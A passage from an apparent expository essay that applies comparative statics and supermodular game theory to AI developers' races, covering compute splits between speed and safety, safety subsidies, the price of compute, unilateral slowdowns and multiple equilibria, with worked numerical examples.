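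Suppose the best way to divide 4 units is 3 for speed and 1 for safety. Moving one unit from speed to safety is then worthwhile at $(4,0)$, because it leads to the best division, $(3,1)$. With 5 units, the same move leads from $(5,0)$ to $(4,1)$. The added safety is worth at least as much as before, because safety complements speed and there is now more speed. Losing the unit of speed reduces the payoff by no more than before, because speed has diminishing returns. The move is still worthwhile, so the developer has no reason to drop its safety work.

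The argument assumes diminishing returns to speed, which $x^2+3s$ violates, but not to safety. Diminishing returns to safety similarly ensure that speed doesn't fall. With two activities, a condition on only how the developer ranks its options is also enough. When both activities are valuable, the condition in Quah's supplement is that the value of another unit of speed, relative to another unit of safety, falls as speed rises with safety unchanged. Safety then doesn't fall, and the same condition with the two activities exchanged ensures that speed doesn't fall.

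A developer that never reduces its safety effort may still let safety become a negligible share of its compute, as a comparison of the payoffs $3\ln x+\ln s$ and $x+\sqrt{s}$ shows. Both payoffs are supermodular and concave.

| Compute | Speed, safety under $3\ln x+\ln s$ | Speed, safety under $x+\sqrt{s}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.19, 0.06 | 0, 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.75, 0.25 |
| 4 | 3, 1 | 3.75, 0.25 |
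| 16 | 12, 4 | 15.75, 0.25 |

Under the logarithmic payoff, or any $a\ln x+b\ln s$ with positive weights, both activities grow in proportion to the budget. Under the other payoff, the first 0.25 units go to safety and the rest goes to speed. The two payoffs give the same choice when the developer has 1 unit of compute, so observing its choice at that budget would not reveal what it would do with 16. Quah's theorem rules out a fall in safety as the budget grows, but a modeller who wants to predict the share spent on safety still has to justify a particular payoff function.

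### A safety subsidy under different constraints

Barthel and Sabarwal (2017), in *Directional Monotone Comparative Statics*, extended Quah's approach to find when one chosen part of a plan rises, whatever happens to the others. Their method can handle a larger budget and a change in the payoff at the same time. With two activities, it can also handle some budgets that the developer must spend in whole units, such as entire clusters of chips.

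A payment per unit of safety raises the gain from safety without directly changing the gain from speed, so it never lowers safety under any fixed constraint. If the developer must use exactly $K$ units of compute, any increase in safety lowers speed by the same amount, even if speed and safety are complements. When the developer could buy extra safety freely, speed instead rose with safety.

A limit on risk can reverse the effect again. Barthel and Sabarwal apply their method to a polluting firm that chooses its output $q$ and how much pollution to clean up, $a$, with net emissions fixed at $q-a=e$. When cleanup gets cheaper, the firm cleans up more, which lets it produce more. Similarly, if a regulator held a developer to a fixed value of $x-s$, subsidising safety would raise speed. The effect of a safety subsidy on speed therefore depends on whether the developer has a fixed amount of compute,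 can buy more, or faces a limit on risk.

### What cheaper compute does

Governments may find it hard to subsidise safety alone, because the same chips can serve both purposes. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, therefore studied the price of all compute. In their model, each developer buys compute at price $r$ and divides it between performance and safety. Performance $p$ and safety $z$ are

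$$p=BX_p^\beta,\qquad z=A X_s^\alpha p^{-\theta},$$

where $X_p$ and $X_s$ are the compute spent on each. The constants $A$ and $B$ measure productivity, while $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how quickly safety and performance grow with compute. If $\theta$ is positive, better performance makes safety harder to achieve.

A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. In the main version, any developer can cause a disaster for everyone, and $z$ is the odds that a given developer does not, so it avoids causing one with probability $z/(1+z)$. If there is no disaster, the winner gets a prize worth 1. If there is a disaster, nobody gets the prize and each developer $i$ loses $d_i$. In an alternative version, only the winner can cause a disaster.

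When $\theta$ is positive, extra safety compute lowers the hazard that performance compute adds, so the two are complements in the sense above. But complementarity alone doesn't determine whether cheaper compute makes a disaster less likely, since the developer may buy more of both. For two identical developers, Jensen and colleagues find that cheaper compute improves safety if $\theta<\alpha/\beta$ and reduces it if $\theta>\alpha/\beta$.

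Multiplying both kinds of compute by the same number $c>1$ multiplies safety by $c^{\alpha-\theta\beta}$, which exceeds 1 only if $\alpha>\theta\beta$. Let $\alpha=\beta=0.5$, and suppose a developer with odds of 3 to 1 against causing a disaster quadruples both kinds of compute. Its performance doubles in every row of this table.

| $\theta$ | New odds against causing a disaster | Probability of not causing one |
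|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.2 to 1 | 81% |
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 2 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |

People who disagree about raising the price of compute may therefore disagree about how quickly safety becomes harder as performance improves. Jensen and colleagues had some evidence that safety on certain benchmarks improves as a power law in compute, but noted that this had been studied far less than performance.

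They also considered subsidies for individual developers. As the price that one developer pays falls towards zero, the probability of a safe outcome approaches 1, provided that disasters harm the developers and the prize is fixed. The developer's rivals can barely compete, so it can focus on safety. If better performance were valuable even without competition, a dominant developer could still have reason to favour it over safety. A smaller subsidy, however, can make a disaster more likely even when the prize is fixed.

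The effect of a moderate subsidy on safety depends on who receives it. Jensen and colleagues compared two developers, one twice as productive as the other at improving performance, with a subsidy that halved the recipient's price. If every developer can cause a disaster and $\theta$ is low, subsidising the less productive developer is safer, because a wider gap pushes that developer to cut corners. If $\theta$ is high, subsidising the more productive one is safer, because this relieves some of the competitive pressure on it. At the highest values of $\theta$ they illustrate, giving no subsidy is safest. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the more productive developer is safer whenever $\theta>-1$.

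Supporting the more cautious developer is not always safer either. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the developers disagree enough about how hard safety is to achieve, it is better to subsidise the one that thinks it is harder. This fails if every developer can cause a disaster. If the developers differ in how much a disaster would harm them, it is often better to subsidise the one it would harm less, because that developer would sacrifice more safety to keep up than its rival would.

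These results are weaker than theorems, because Jensen and colleagues solved for equilibria numerically at selected parameter values and accepted a claim if it held at all of them. The condition $\theta>\alpha/\beta$ is also specific to the power laws they assume. For other functions, the effect of multiplying both kinds of compute could change sign as a developer grows, so cheaper compute might improve safety at one scale and reduce it at another.

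### Where the compute for safety comes from

Gan (2026) questions the assumption that compute spent on safety must come from capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* divides a developer's compute among capability research, safety research and serving customers, with baseline shares of 50, 5 and 45 percent. Gan cites Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool", which suggests that a developer can move chips between these uses. If so, the developer can expand safety research by using less compute to serve customers, and every capability still arrives on its original date.

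In the model, a regulator chooses between the two sources of compute to reduce catastrophe risk while limiting the services that customers lose. The same amount of compute from either source supports the same amount of safety research. Taking it from capability research also gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate before each new capability arrives, but it prolongs exposure to risk at each capability level and delays better services.

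A developer gives up less by taking compute from customers than from capability research if customers would receive more than 63.5 percent of compute once the period of rapid development ended. Below that share, it gives up less by taking compute from capability research. In one developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, which Gan says would favour taking compute from capability research.

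In Gan's main scenario, the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent without extra safety compute. Moving compute from customers to safety, most heavily in the early months, lowers it to 51 percent. Of the rules Gan tested that also cut capability research, the best lowers it by less than one further percentage point. These figures come from a hypothetical scenario, and Gan's regulator does not have to consider how a developer would respond to a rival. But they show that a large increase in safety need not slow capability research, whereas it must when $x+s=K$.

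Safety research may also advance capability directly. Suppose each unit of safety compute contributes as much to capability as $\rho$ units of capability research, where $\rho$ is between 0 and 1. Moving one unit of compute from capability research to safety then slows development as much as losing $1-\rho$ units of capability research would, while moving one unit from serving customers to safety speeds it up as much as adding $\rho$ units would. A rule that sets a minimum share of compute for safety could therefore speed a developer up or slow it down, depending on which use of compute the developer cuts to comply.

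## How rivals respond when one developer commits to slow down

The results so far hold rivals' speeds fixed. Now suppose developer 1 commits to a speed $x_1$, and a rival, developer 2, observes this before choosing its own speed. Rivals can respond only to a limit they can see and believe, so a secret or easily reversed slowdown would not influence them in the same way.

### The direct effect and the strategic effect

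Let $R(x_1)$ be the rival's best response. Developer 1's payoff is then $U_1(x_1,R(x_1))$, and a small change in its commitment changes this payoff at the rate

$$\frac{dU_1}{dx_1}=\underbrace{\frac{\partial U_1}{\partial x_1}}_{\text{direct effect}}+\underbrace{\frac{\partial U_1}{\partial x_2}\,R'(x_1)}_{\text{strategic effect}}.$$

The direct effect is developer 1's gain or loss from slowing down if the rival kept its old speed. The strategic effect is the further gain or loss from the rival's response. Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, in *Multimarket Oligopoly* (1985), showed that the sign of the strategic effect depends on whether the firms' actions are complements or substitutes. In a race, the slope of the rival's best response, $R'(x_1)$, has the same sign as the cross-partial derivative $\partial^2U_2/\partial x_1\partial x_2$, which is positive for complements and negative for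 substitutes. This derivative involves only the rival's payoff, so developer 1 can't predict the response by studying its own incentives.

Earlier work on how established firms deter new ones looked at the total profits of potential entrants, and concluded that established firms would build more capacity than they needed. Bulow and colleagues looked instead at the marginal profits of existing competitors, and found that firms invest too little in fixed costs when their actions are complements. They also showed that whether actions are complements doesn't depend only on whether firms compete on price or quantity. Actions are complements when firms compete on price and demand is linear, and also when they compete on quantity and demand has a constant elasticity. Similarly, we can't determine whether AI developers' speeds are complements just from knowing that they are in a race.

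Whether developer 1 gains by committing depends on both the rival's response and $\partial U_1/\partial x_2$, the effect of the rival's speed on developer 1's payoff. This effect is negative if a faster rival takes market share and adds to the danger. If developer 1 starts from its best speed, a very small change has no direct effect on its payoff, so only the rival's response matters. A small slowdown then benefits developer 1 under complements and harms it under substitutes. A large slowdown also directly lowers developer 1's payoff, and this loss can outweigh the benefit of a slower rival.

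For example, suppose developer $i$ chooses speed $x_i$ and receives the payoff $4+ax_i+cx_ix_j-x_i^2/2-2x_j$, so its best response is $a+cx_j$. Speeds are complements with $a=1$ and $c=0.5$, and substitutes with $a=3$ and $c=-0.5$. If neither developer can commit, both choose a speed of 2 in either case.

| Developer 1's speed | Rival's speed, complements | Payoffs (developer 1, rival) | Rival's speed, substitutes | Payoffs (developer 1, rival) |
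|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2, 2 | 2 | 2, 2 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.25, 3.13 | 2.5 | 0.25, 5.13 |
| 0 | 1 | 2, 4.5 | 3 | −2, 8.5 |

Under complements, developer 1 gains 0.25 by halving its speed. If it stops entirely, the rival slows further, but developer 1 is no better off than without the commitment. The rival gains more than developer 1 from either commitment. This fits an old result that moving first is a disadvantage when choices are complements and an advantage when they are substitutes (mentioned in Hamilton, Bontems and Lepore, 2013, *Oligopoly Intermediation, Relative Rivalry, and the Mode of Competition*). Two developers might each benefit from committing to slow down but wait for the other to do it.

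### Which commitments pay

Fudenberg and Tirole (1984), in *The Fat-Cat Effect, the Puppy-Dog Ploy, and the Lean and Hungry Look*, named the four possible cases. Economists call a commitment "tough" if it makes a firm more aggressive later, and "soft" if it makes the firm less aggressive. In an AI race, building a large data centre might be tough, and accepting a binding limit on training would be soft.

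| Commitment | Complements | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Tough (developer 1 goes faster) | Rival speeds up, so developer 1 should hold back: the puppy dog | Rival slows down, so developer 1 should invest more: the top dog |
| Soft (developer 1 goes slower) | Rival slows down, so developer 1 should commit: the fat cat | Rival speeds up, so developer 1 should not commit: the lean and hungry look |

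*The Fudenberg-Tirole Taxonomy* gives the example of a fat cat that enters Sony's market with a small capacity so that Sony won't feel threatened. The advice in the table covers only the strategic effect and assumes that a faster rival hurts developer 1. If the rival published discoveries that developer 1 could use, developer 1 might be worse off when the rival slowed down.

The same reversal occurs in trade policy. In *Export Subsidies and International Market Share Rivalry*, Brander and Spencer (1984) made a case for subsidising exporters that holds when firms' choices are substitutes. If the choices are complements, the best policy is a tax on exports. Hamilton and colleagues credit this result to Eaton and Grossman. Bian, Head and Orr point out that it isn't obvious which kind of competition prevails in a given industry.

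The table also assumes that the commitment doesn't directly shift the rival's best-response function. Von Ungern-Sternberg objected to this restriction in *A Note on Fat Cats and Puppy Dogs* (1999). Suppose that in the complements example, engineers leave developer 1 for the rival when developer 1 halves its speed, and this raises the rival's marginal gain from speed by 1. The rival then speeds up from 2 to 2.5 instead of slowing to 1.5. Conversely, developer 1 could slow a rival even if speeds were substitutes, by no longer publishing its capability research when it slowed down.

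### When developers pay for speed

The sign of the response can also depend on when a developer pays for its research. Suppose a developer chooses the rate $h$ at which it achieves a breakthrough, and the first to achieve one wins a prize worth 4. Let $b$ be the rivals' total breakthrough rate plus the discount rate. The probability that the race is still going at time $t$, multiplied by the discount factor, is $e^{-(h+b)t}$. The expected value of the prize today is therefore

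$$\int_0^\infty 4h\,e^{-(h+b)t}\,dt=\frac{4h}{h+b}.$$

Let speed cost $h^2/2$. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, assumed that a firm pays for all its research at the start. The payoff is then $4h/(h+b)-h^2/2$, and setting its derivative to zero gives

$$h(h+b)^2=4b.$$

Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, assumed instead that a firm keeps paying until somebody wins, apart from a fixed cost at the start that doesn't affect its choice of speed. The discounted length of the race is $1/(h+b)$ on average, so the payoff, leaving out the fixed cost, is $(4h-h^2/2)/(h+b)$. Setting its derivative to zero gives

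$$4b-bh-\tfrac12h^2=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad h=\sqrt{b^2+8b}-b.$$

The next table gives the best responses. In the middle row, the developer pays $h^2/4$ at the start and $h^2/4$ per unit of time until the race ends.

| | $b=0.5$ | $b=1$ | $b=2$ | $b=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays at the start | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Pays both ways | 1.10 | 1.22 | 1.23 | 1.06 |
| Pays until the race ends | 1.56 | 2.00 | 2.47 | 2.93 |

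When the developer pays at the start, its marginal gain from speed before costs is $4b/(h+b)^2$. The derivative with respect to $b$ is $4(h-b)/(h+b)^3$, which is positive only if $h>b$. A developer faster than all its rivals together will probably win, and when a rival speeds up, extra speed helps protect that lead. A slower developer will probably lose, and a faster rival makes it more likely that any extra research is wasted. The cost of speed doesn't appear in the derivative, so the sign condition holds for every cost function. With two or more equally fast developers, $b$ is larger than $h$ for each of them, so their speeds are substitutes.

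When the developer pays until the race ends, let $v$ be its best possible payoff and $c(h)$ any cost function. No speed gives more than $v$, so $4h-c(h)\le v(h+b)$, with equality at the best speed. The best speed therefore also maximises

$$(4-v)h-c(h).$$

A breakthrough gives the developer a payoff of 4 but ends a race that was worth $v$ to it. Faster rivals reduce $v$, so the net gain from a breakthrough, $4 - v$, rises. By Topkis's theorem, if $v$ is positive, the developer never slows down when its rivals speed up, whatever the cost function.

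If three identical developers race with a discount rate of 0.1 and one drops out, the other two speed up from 0.93 to 1.00 in Loury's model but slow down from 3.21 to 2.70 in Lee and Wilde's. The same difference between the models led Loury to conclude that each firm invests less when more firms compete, and Lee and Wilde to conclude that each invests more.

AI developers pay in both ways, since they may buy chips years ahead but can stop paying salaries or renting computing power once they give up. In the middle row of the table, the developer's best speed first rises with its rivals' speed and then falls. To predict the response to a slowdown in this model, we would have to know how fast the developer's rivals already were and how much of its spending it could still cancel if it lost.

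A developer can't build up a lead in either model because its past research has no effect on its current chance of success, as *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* explains. Both models also leave out catastrophe, so they can't represent a developer that slows down because it has more to lose.

### Gan's race with a shared risk

Gan's model includes both leads and catastrophe. Developer $i$ spends a constant share $x_i$ of its computing power on capability research and completes a period of rapid development after $T(x_i)$ months. Its research adds $H(x_i)/N$ to the cumulative hazard that all $N$ developers face. Its payoff is

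$$U_i=\exp\!\Big(-\frac1N\sum_{m=1}^N H(x_m)\Big)\,e^{-rT(x_i)}\,(B+\Pi p_i),\qquad p_i=\frac{e^{-\kappa T(x_i)}}{\sum_m e^{-\kappa T(x_m)}}.$$

As before, $B$ is the business and $\Pi$ is the prize. The discount rate is $r$, and $\kappa$ measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning.

Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. Each developer's hazard is then a separate term, and the discount depends only on the developer's own arrival date. Rivals' speeds therefore affect its choice only through $\ln(B+\Pi p_i)$. Arriving a month earlier raises this term at the rate $\kappa q(p_i)$, where

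$$q(p)=\frac{\Pi p(1-p)}{B+\Pi p}.$$

When a rival slows down, developer $i$'s chance of winning rises. Whether it then speeds up or slows down depends on whether $q$ increases or decreases with $p$. If $\tau_i$ is the number of months that developer $i$ saves per unit of research share, the cross-partial derivative of $\ln U_i$ with respect to the two developers' research shares is

$$-\,q'(p_i)\,(\kappa\tau_i p_i)(\kappa\tau_j p_j).$$

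Both factors in parentheses are positive, so speeds are complements if $q$ falls as $p$ rises. Differentiating $q$ gives

$$q'(p)=\Pi\cdot\frac{B-2Bp-\Pi p^2}{(B+\Pi p)^2}.$$

When one of three or more equal developers slows down, the others' chances of winning move closer to even. This raises $p(1-p)$, in the numerator of $q$, and encourages them to race harder, because a month's lead makes the most difference at even odds. But the slowdown also raises the denominator, $B+\Pi p$, which is what they would lose in a catastrophe, and this encourages them to slow down. The second effect is stronger if the prize $\Pi$ is large compared with the business $B$.

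If all developers are equally fast, each has $p=1/N$. The numerator of this fraction is then negative, and speeds are complements, when

$$\frac{\Pi}{B}>N(N-2).$$

The same formula for $q$ applies if one developer almost stops, so that the others each win with probability $1/(N-1)$. The others slow down if $q$ is lower at $1/(N-1)$ than at $1/N$, which requires $\Pi/B>N^2-3N+1$. This result assumes, as Gan does for the main results, that the hazard avoided by delaying another month rises with the research share.

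| Developers | Rivals slow after a small cut if $\Pi/B$ exceeds | Equivalent prize share of industry value | Rivals slow after a near-halt if $\Pi/B$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 50% | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 67% | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | 75% | 11 |

Industry value here means the prize plus all $N$ businesses. With two developers, any prize makes the rival slow down too. With more developers, rivals slow down only if the prize is above a threshold, which rises quickly with the number of developers. If the prize is worth three times the business, a small cut by one developer slows its rival when there are two developers, but gives the others a reason to speed up when there are four or five. But in Gan's calibration, when there are four or five developers, they already use the maximum of 95 percent of their computing power for capability research, so they couldn't speed up.

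### Why a small cut and a near-halt have different effects

In Gan's baseline, where $N=3$ and $\Pi/B=3$, rivals don't respond when one developer makes a small cut, but they reduce their research share from 50 to 35 percent when it nearly halts. The values of $q$ explain both results.

| | $p=1/3$ | $p=0.4$ | $p=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\Pi/B=1$ | 0.167 | 0.171 | 0.167 |
| $\Pi/B=3$ | 0.333 | 0.327 | 0.300 |
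| $\Pi/B=9$ | 0.500 | 0.470 | 0.409 |

In the middle row, $q$ peaks at $p=1/3$, so its derivative there is zero and a small change in $p$ has almost no effect on it. A near-halt by one developer raises each remaining developer's chance to almost one half, where $q$ is about 10 percent lower. The cross-partial derivative gives only the slope at the starting point, so it doesn't measure the effect of this larger change.

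If $\Pi/B$ is between 1 and 3, a small cut by one of three developers makes the others speed up, but a near-halt makes them slow down. A regulator who saw rivals speed up after a modest slowdown could therefore wrongly conclude that they would speed up even more after a pause.

The change from 50 to 35 percent seems large for a 10 percent change in $q$. A developer in the model accepts another month of delay if this avoids enough hazard. In the baseline, that month must reduce the industry's cumulative hazard by 0.083 if all developers delay together. After the near-halt, Gan's parameters imply that a reduction of about 0.076 is enough. The benefit of an extra month changes slowly with the research share in this range, so developers must cut their research a lot before the benefit falls to the new threshold. The cut delays their arrival by only about two months, from 18 to 20, partly because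 their computing power keeps growing.

### What one developer's restraint achieves

Gan compares restraint by one developer with a rule that imposes the same research share on all three. Without either, the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent.

| Restrained developer's research share | Rivals' research share | Probability of catastrophe | Probability under a common rule | Share of the common rule's reduction achieved |
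|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |

The share of 0.06 percent would maximise the three developers' joint payoff. If only one developer adopts it, the probability of catastrophe falls by 18 percentage points, which is 27 percent of the reduction if all three adopted it. Most of the fall comes from the change in that developer's own research. If its rivals had stayed at 50 percent, the probability would still have fallen from 75 to about 61 percent, so their response accounts for only about 4 of the 18 points.

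The restrained developer doesn't gain, even though its rivals slow down. Applying the payoff formula to Gan's figures shows that it loses about 2 percent of its expected payoff by cutting its research to 10 percent, 4 percent by cutting to 5 percent, and a fifth by cutting to 0.06 percent. Each rival's payoff rises by about 40 percent in the first case and more than doubles in the last, because the rival is safer and more likely to win. The smaller losses suggest that a developer that cared somewhat about people outside the industry might cut its research to 10 percent on its own. A voluntary agreement among all three developers to cut research to 0.06 percent would not hold in the model, because each would gain by speeding up again.

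Gan describes these numbers as a scenario, not estimates of any developer's capabilities or of the risk of catastrophe. The 75 percent probability and the 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that the prize makes up half of the industry's value. With three developers, this is exactly the share at which a small cut has no effect on rivals.

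Someone who observes only that three developers choose a research share of 50 percent while racing can infer the product of $\kappa$ and the prize's share of industry value, but not the prize share itself. The developers would also choose 50 percent if the prize share were 40 percent and the contest more sensitive, or if the prize share were 60 percent and the contest less sensitive. The observer could not tell these two cases apart, even though rivals would speed up after a small cut in the first and slow down in the second.

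## When rivals' speeds reinforce one another

If speeds are complements for every developer, each round of responses to a slowdown pushes speeds the same way as the round before. We can then tell which way the equilibrium shifts without knowing the exact payoffs.

Economists call such a game supermodular. When each developer chooses only a speed, the main requirement is that its payoff has increasing differences in its own speed and each rival's speed. If it also chooses other things, such as how many staff to hire, its own actions must complement one another too. Payoffs must also satisfy a weak form of continuity.

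### The fastest and slowest equilibria

For a list $x$ of speeds, one for each developer, let $f(x)$ be the list of each developer's best response to the others' speeds, using the fastest if several tie. In a supermodular race, raising any speed in $x$ never lowers any speed in $f(x)$. A list that $f$ leaves unchanged is a Nash equilibrium.

Tarski's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a function of this kind leaves at least one list unchanged, and that there is a highest and a lowest such list. This is easiest to see with a single speed $x$ between 0 and 1. The graph of $f(x)$ starts on or above the diagonal $f(x) = x$ at 0 and ends on or below it at 1. Any jumps are upwards, so the graph must meet the diagonal somewhere. For lists of speeds, the theorem requires a complete lattice. Lists of speeds between 0 and 1 form one because every set of them has a least upper bound and a greatest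 lower bound.

Topkis used this theorem in 1979 to show that supermodular games have a highest and a lowest equilibrium, and gave a procedure for finding them. Every developer moves at its fastest equilibrium speed in the highest equilibrium and at its slowest in the lowest. Vives (1990) studied the existence and ordering of equilibria when payoffs need not have a single peak.

Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, proved that the slowest and fastest equilibria both rise with any parameter that raises developers' gains from speed. The fastest equilibrium is the least upper bound of all lists of speeds $x$ at which $f(x)\ge x$, meaning that each developer has a best response at least as fast as its current speed. A tax on speed never raises $f(x)$, so some lists may stop meeting this condition but no new ones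 can meet it, and the least upper bound cannot rise. A similar argument covers the slowest equilibrium.

The same reasoning applies to a ceiling on speed, which removes a developer's fastest options. It also holds when the tax or ceiling applies to only some developers. If one developer commits to a fixed speed, the others play a supermodular game with that speed as a parameter. Lowering the committed speed never raises the fastest or slowest equilibrium of that game, however many developers are in it. The argument fails for a policy that taxes some developers and subsidises others, because it lowers some best responses and raises others.

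### Why the total response exceeds the direct one

In the earlier example, each of the two developers has a best response of $1+0.5y$ to a rival's speed $y$, so both choose a speed of 2. Suppose a tax lowers each best response by 0.1. If its rival stayed at 2, each developer would slow to 1.9. But because its rival also slows to 1.9, each developer slows by another 0.05, then another 0.025, and so on. Both end up at 1.8, so the total response is twice the direct one.

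Reinforcement between rivals creates a multiplier effect. If each developer slows by $\beta$ when all its rivals slow by 1, and $\beta$ is less than 1, the total response to a common tax is $1/(1-\beta)$ times the direct response. This formula assumes linear best responses and identical developers, but the total response is at least as large as the direct one in every supermodular race that starts and ends in its fastest equilibrium. After the tax, each developer's rivals are no faster than before, so it goes no faster than it would if the tax had changed but its rivals' speeds had not.

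A researcher who compares developers within one race can easily miss part of a tax's effect. If only developer 1 is taxed, its speed falls from 2 to 1.87, and its untaxed rival's speed falls to 1.93. The gap between them is 0.07, half of the fall in developer 1's speed.

Milgrom and Roberts's model of an arms race shows what determines the size of the multiplier. If we read arms as speed, each of two developers gets $B(x_i-x_j)-C(x_i)$, where $B$ is the value of its lead and $C$ is the cost of speed. The model assumes that $B$ is concave, so falling further behind hurts more than getting further ahead helps. A faster rival then raises the value of extra speed, whatever the shape of $C$. With a tax of $t$ per unit of speed, the direct and total responses are

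$$\text{direct: } -\frac{1}{C''-B''},\qquad \text{total: } -\frac{1}{C''}.$$

The total response has a smaller denominator because the lead is zero whenever both developers go at the same speed, so the curvature of $B$ drops out. If $C''=1$ and $B''=-3$, the total response is four times the direct one. When the marginal cost of speed always rises, this race has only one equilibrium, because both developers are equally fast in the fastest and slowest equilibria of a symmetric game, and only one common speed satisfies $C'(x)=B'(0)-t$.

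### A race with three equilibria

Complementarity can also be strong enough to produce several equilibria. Let two identical developers choose speeds between 0 and 1, and let developer $i$'s payoff be

$$U_i=x_i(3x_j^2-2x_j^3)-\tfrac12x_i^2-t\,x_i-2x_j.$$

The tax on each unit of speed is $t$, and the last term is the harm a developer suffers from its rival's speed. If the rival's speed is $y$, the best response is $3y^2-2y^3-t$, or 0 if this is negative. It rises with $y$, most steeply when the rival is at half speed. Since the developers are identical, they choose the same speed in every equilibrium.

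| Tax | Slow equilibrium | Middle equilibrium | Fast equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| 0.09 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| 0.10 | 0 | None | None |

As the tax rises, the fast equilibrium falls and the slow one stays at 0, as Milgrom and Roberts's theorem implies, but the middle equilibrium rises. The slope of the best response there is 1.5 at a tax of 0, so $1/(1-\beta)$ is $-2$, which reverses the sign of the direct response. A modeller who found only the middle equilibrium and differentiated it with respect to the tax would conclude that taxing speed makes developers faster.

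The middle and fast equilibria meet at a speed of about 0.79 when the tax reaches about 0.096, and above that tax the only equilibrium is at 0. A tax of 0.095 slows developers in the fast equilibrium from a speed of 1 to about 0.81. Raising the tax by another 0.005 eventually stops them. If the government then abolished the tax, they would have no reason to start again, because the best response to a rival at 0 is still 0.

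A ceiling on one developer can have an equally large effect. Suppose there is no tax, both developers are at full speed, and developer 1 accepts a ceiling of 0.6. Its rival slows to 0.65. A common ceiling of 0.6 would hold both at 0.6, so extending the ceiling to the rival would slow it only slightly more. But if developer 1 accepts a ceiling of 0.4, the rival slows to 0.35. Developer 1's best response is then 0.28, the rival slows to 0.20, and both speeds continue towards 0, which ends the race. This happens even though the ceiling applies only to developer 1 and stops binding once that developer slows to 0.28.

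Developer 1 would gain from accepting this ceiling, because each developer's payoff is −1.5 in the fast equilibrium and 0 in the slow one. More generally, Milgrom and Roberts showed that if every developer is better off with slower rivals, all of them prefer the slowest equilibrium. Unlike the voluntary agreement in Gan's model, an agreement to move there would hold without enforcement, because no developer would gain by speeding up alone.

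Even the slowest equilibrium may be faster than the developers would like. In the example with best responses of $1+0.5y$, the only equilibrium is at 2, but both developers would be better off if a common ceiling held them at 1.8, because each would gain from having a slower rival and lose little from slowing down itself.

### Safe and unsafe development

The model behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* has the same structure if we consider only players who always choose Safe or always choose Unsafe. A player who always chooses Unsafe loses everything with probability $p$. The table gives each player's expected payoff.

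| | Rival always Safe | Rival always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Always Unsafe | $121.6(1-p)$ | $68(1-p)$ |

The gain from choosing Unsafe rather than Safe is larger by $53.6p$ when the rival is also Unsafe, so the game is supermodular at every level of risk $p$. Raising $p$ lowers this gain whether the rival is Safe or Unsafe. Both players choose Unsafe if $p$ is below about 0.515 and Safe if it is above about 0.921. Between those values, there is one equilibrium in which both choose Unsafe and another in which both choose Safe. Players who start out Unsafe may therefore stay Unsafe as the risk rises from 0.55 to 0.90, but they switch to Safe once it passes about 0.921.

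The intermediate range also has an equilibrium in which players choose at random. Each player chooses Unsafe with probability 0.60 when the risk is 0.7, and with probability 0.81 when the risk is 0.8. In this equilibrium, a higher risk makes players more likely to choose Unsafe, just as the tax raises speed in the middle equilibrium above.

### Why economists discount the middle equilibrium

With a tax of 0.05, the middle equilibrium is at a speed of about 0.60. If both developers are at 0.59, each would rather slow to 0.58, and their speeds keep falling until they reach 0. If both are at 0.62, each would rather speed up to 0.63, and their speeds rise towards 0.94. Developers could stay at the middle equilibrium only if they never made a mistake. McLennan notes that economists generally reject such plainly unstable equilibria.

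Echenique generalized this argument in *Comparative Statics by Adaptive Dynamics and The Correspondence Principle*. Raising the parameter sets off a learning process that leads to larger actions, and if the predicted equilibrium moves the other way, it must be unstable. According to Vives and Vravosinos's (2024) survey, *Strategic complementarity in games*, this second result applies to predictions that change continuously with the parameter. Suppose the developers are at the untaxed middle equilibrium of 0.50 when the government introduces a tax of 0.05. If each responds to the other's latest speed, they slow to 0.45, then to 0.38, 0.27 and 0.13, and then stop, without ever approaching the new middle equilibrium.

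This is a version of Paul Samuelson's correspondence principle, which uses the stability of an equilibrium to work out how it responds to a change. *A weak correspondence principle for models with complementarities* (Echenique, 2004) shows the converse, that predictions which move in the expected direction pick out stable equilibria, only under further regularity conditions.

These arguments depend on how developers adjust. Echenique and Edlin (2004) studied the stability of equilibria in which players randomise. They assumed that players are myopic, responding only to their current beliefs, and that players come to expect higher actions after seeing rivals choose them. Milgrom and Roberts allowed for many kinds of learning, including responding to rivals' latest choices or to the average of their past ones, and found that play eventually stays between the lowest and highest equilibria or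 approaches that range.

AI developers may not fit these assumptions. A developer that plans several years ahead might slow down even when its immediate best response is to speed up, because it expects its rival to slow down too. Large training runs are also infrequent, so developers may adjust their speeds only a few times before the race ends.

The middle equilibrium acts as a threshold even if developers never settle there. When both start at the same speed and adjust myopically, they slow to a halt if they start below it and speed up if they start between it and the fast equilibrium. Two developers at 0.55 would accelerate to full speed without a tax, but a tax of 0.05 moves the threshold above 0.55, so they stop. The rise in the middle equilibrium, which looked perverse, therefore makes the race easier to end.

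### Which equilibrium, and how large a change

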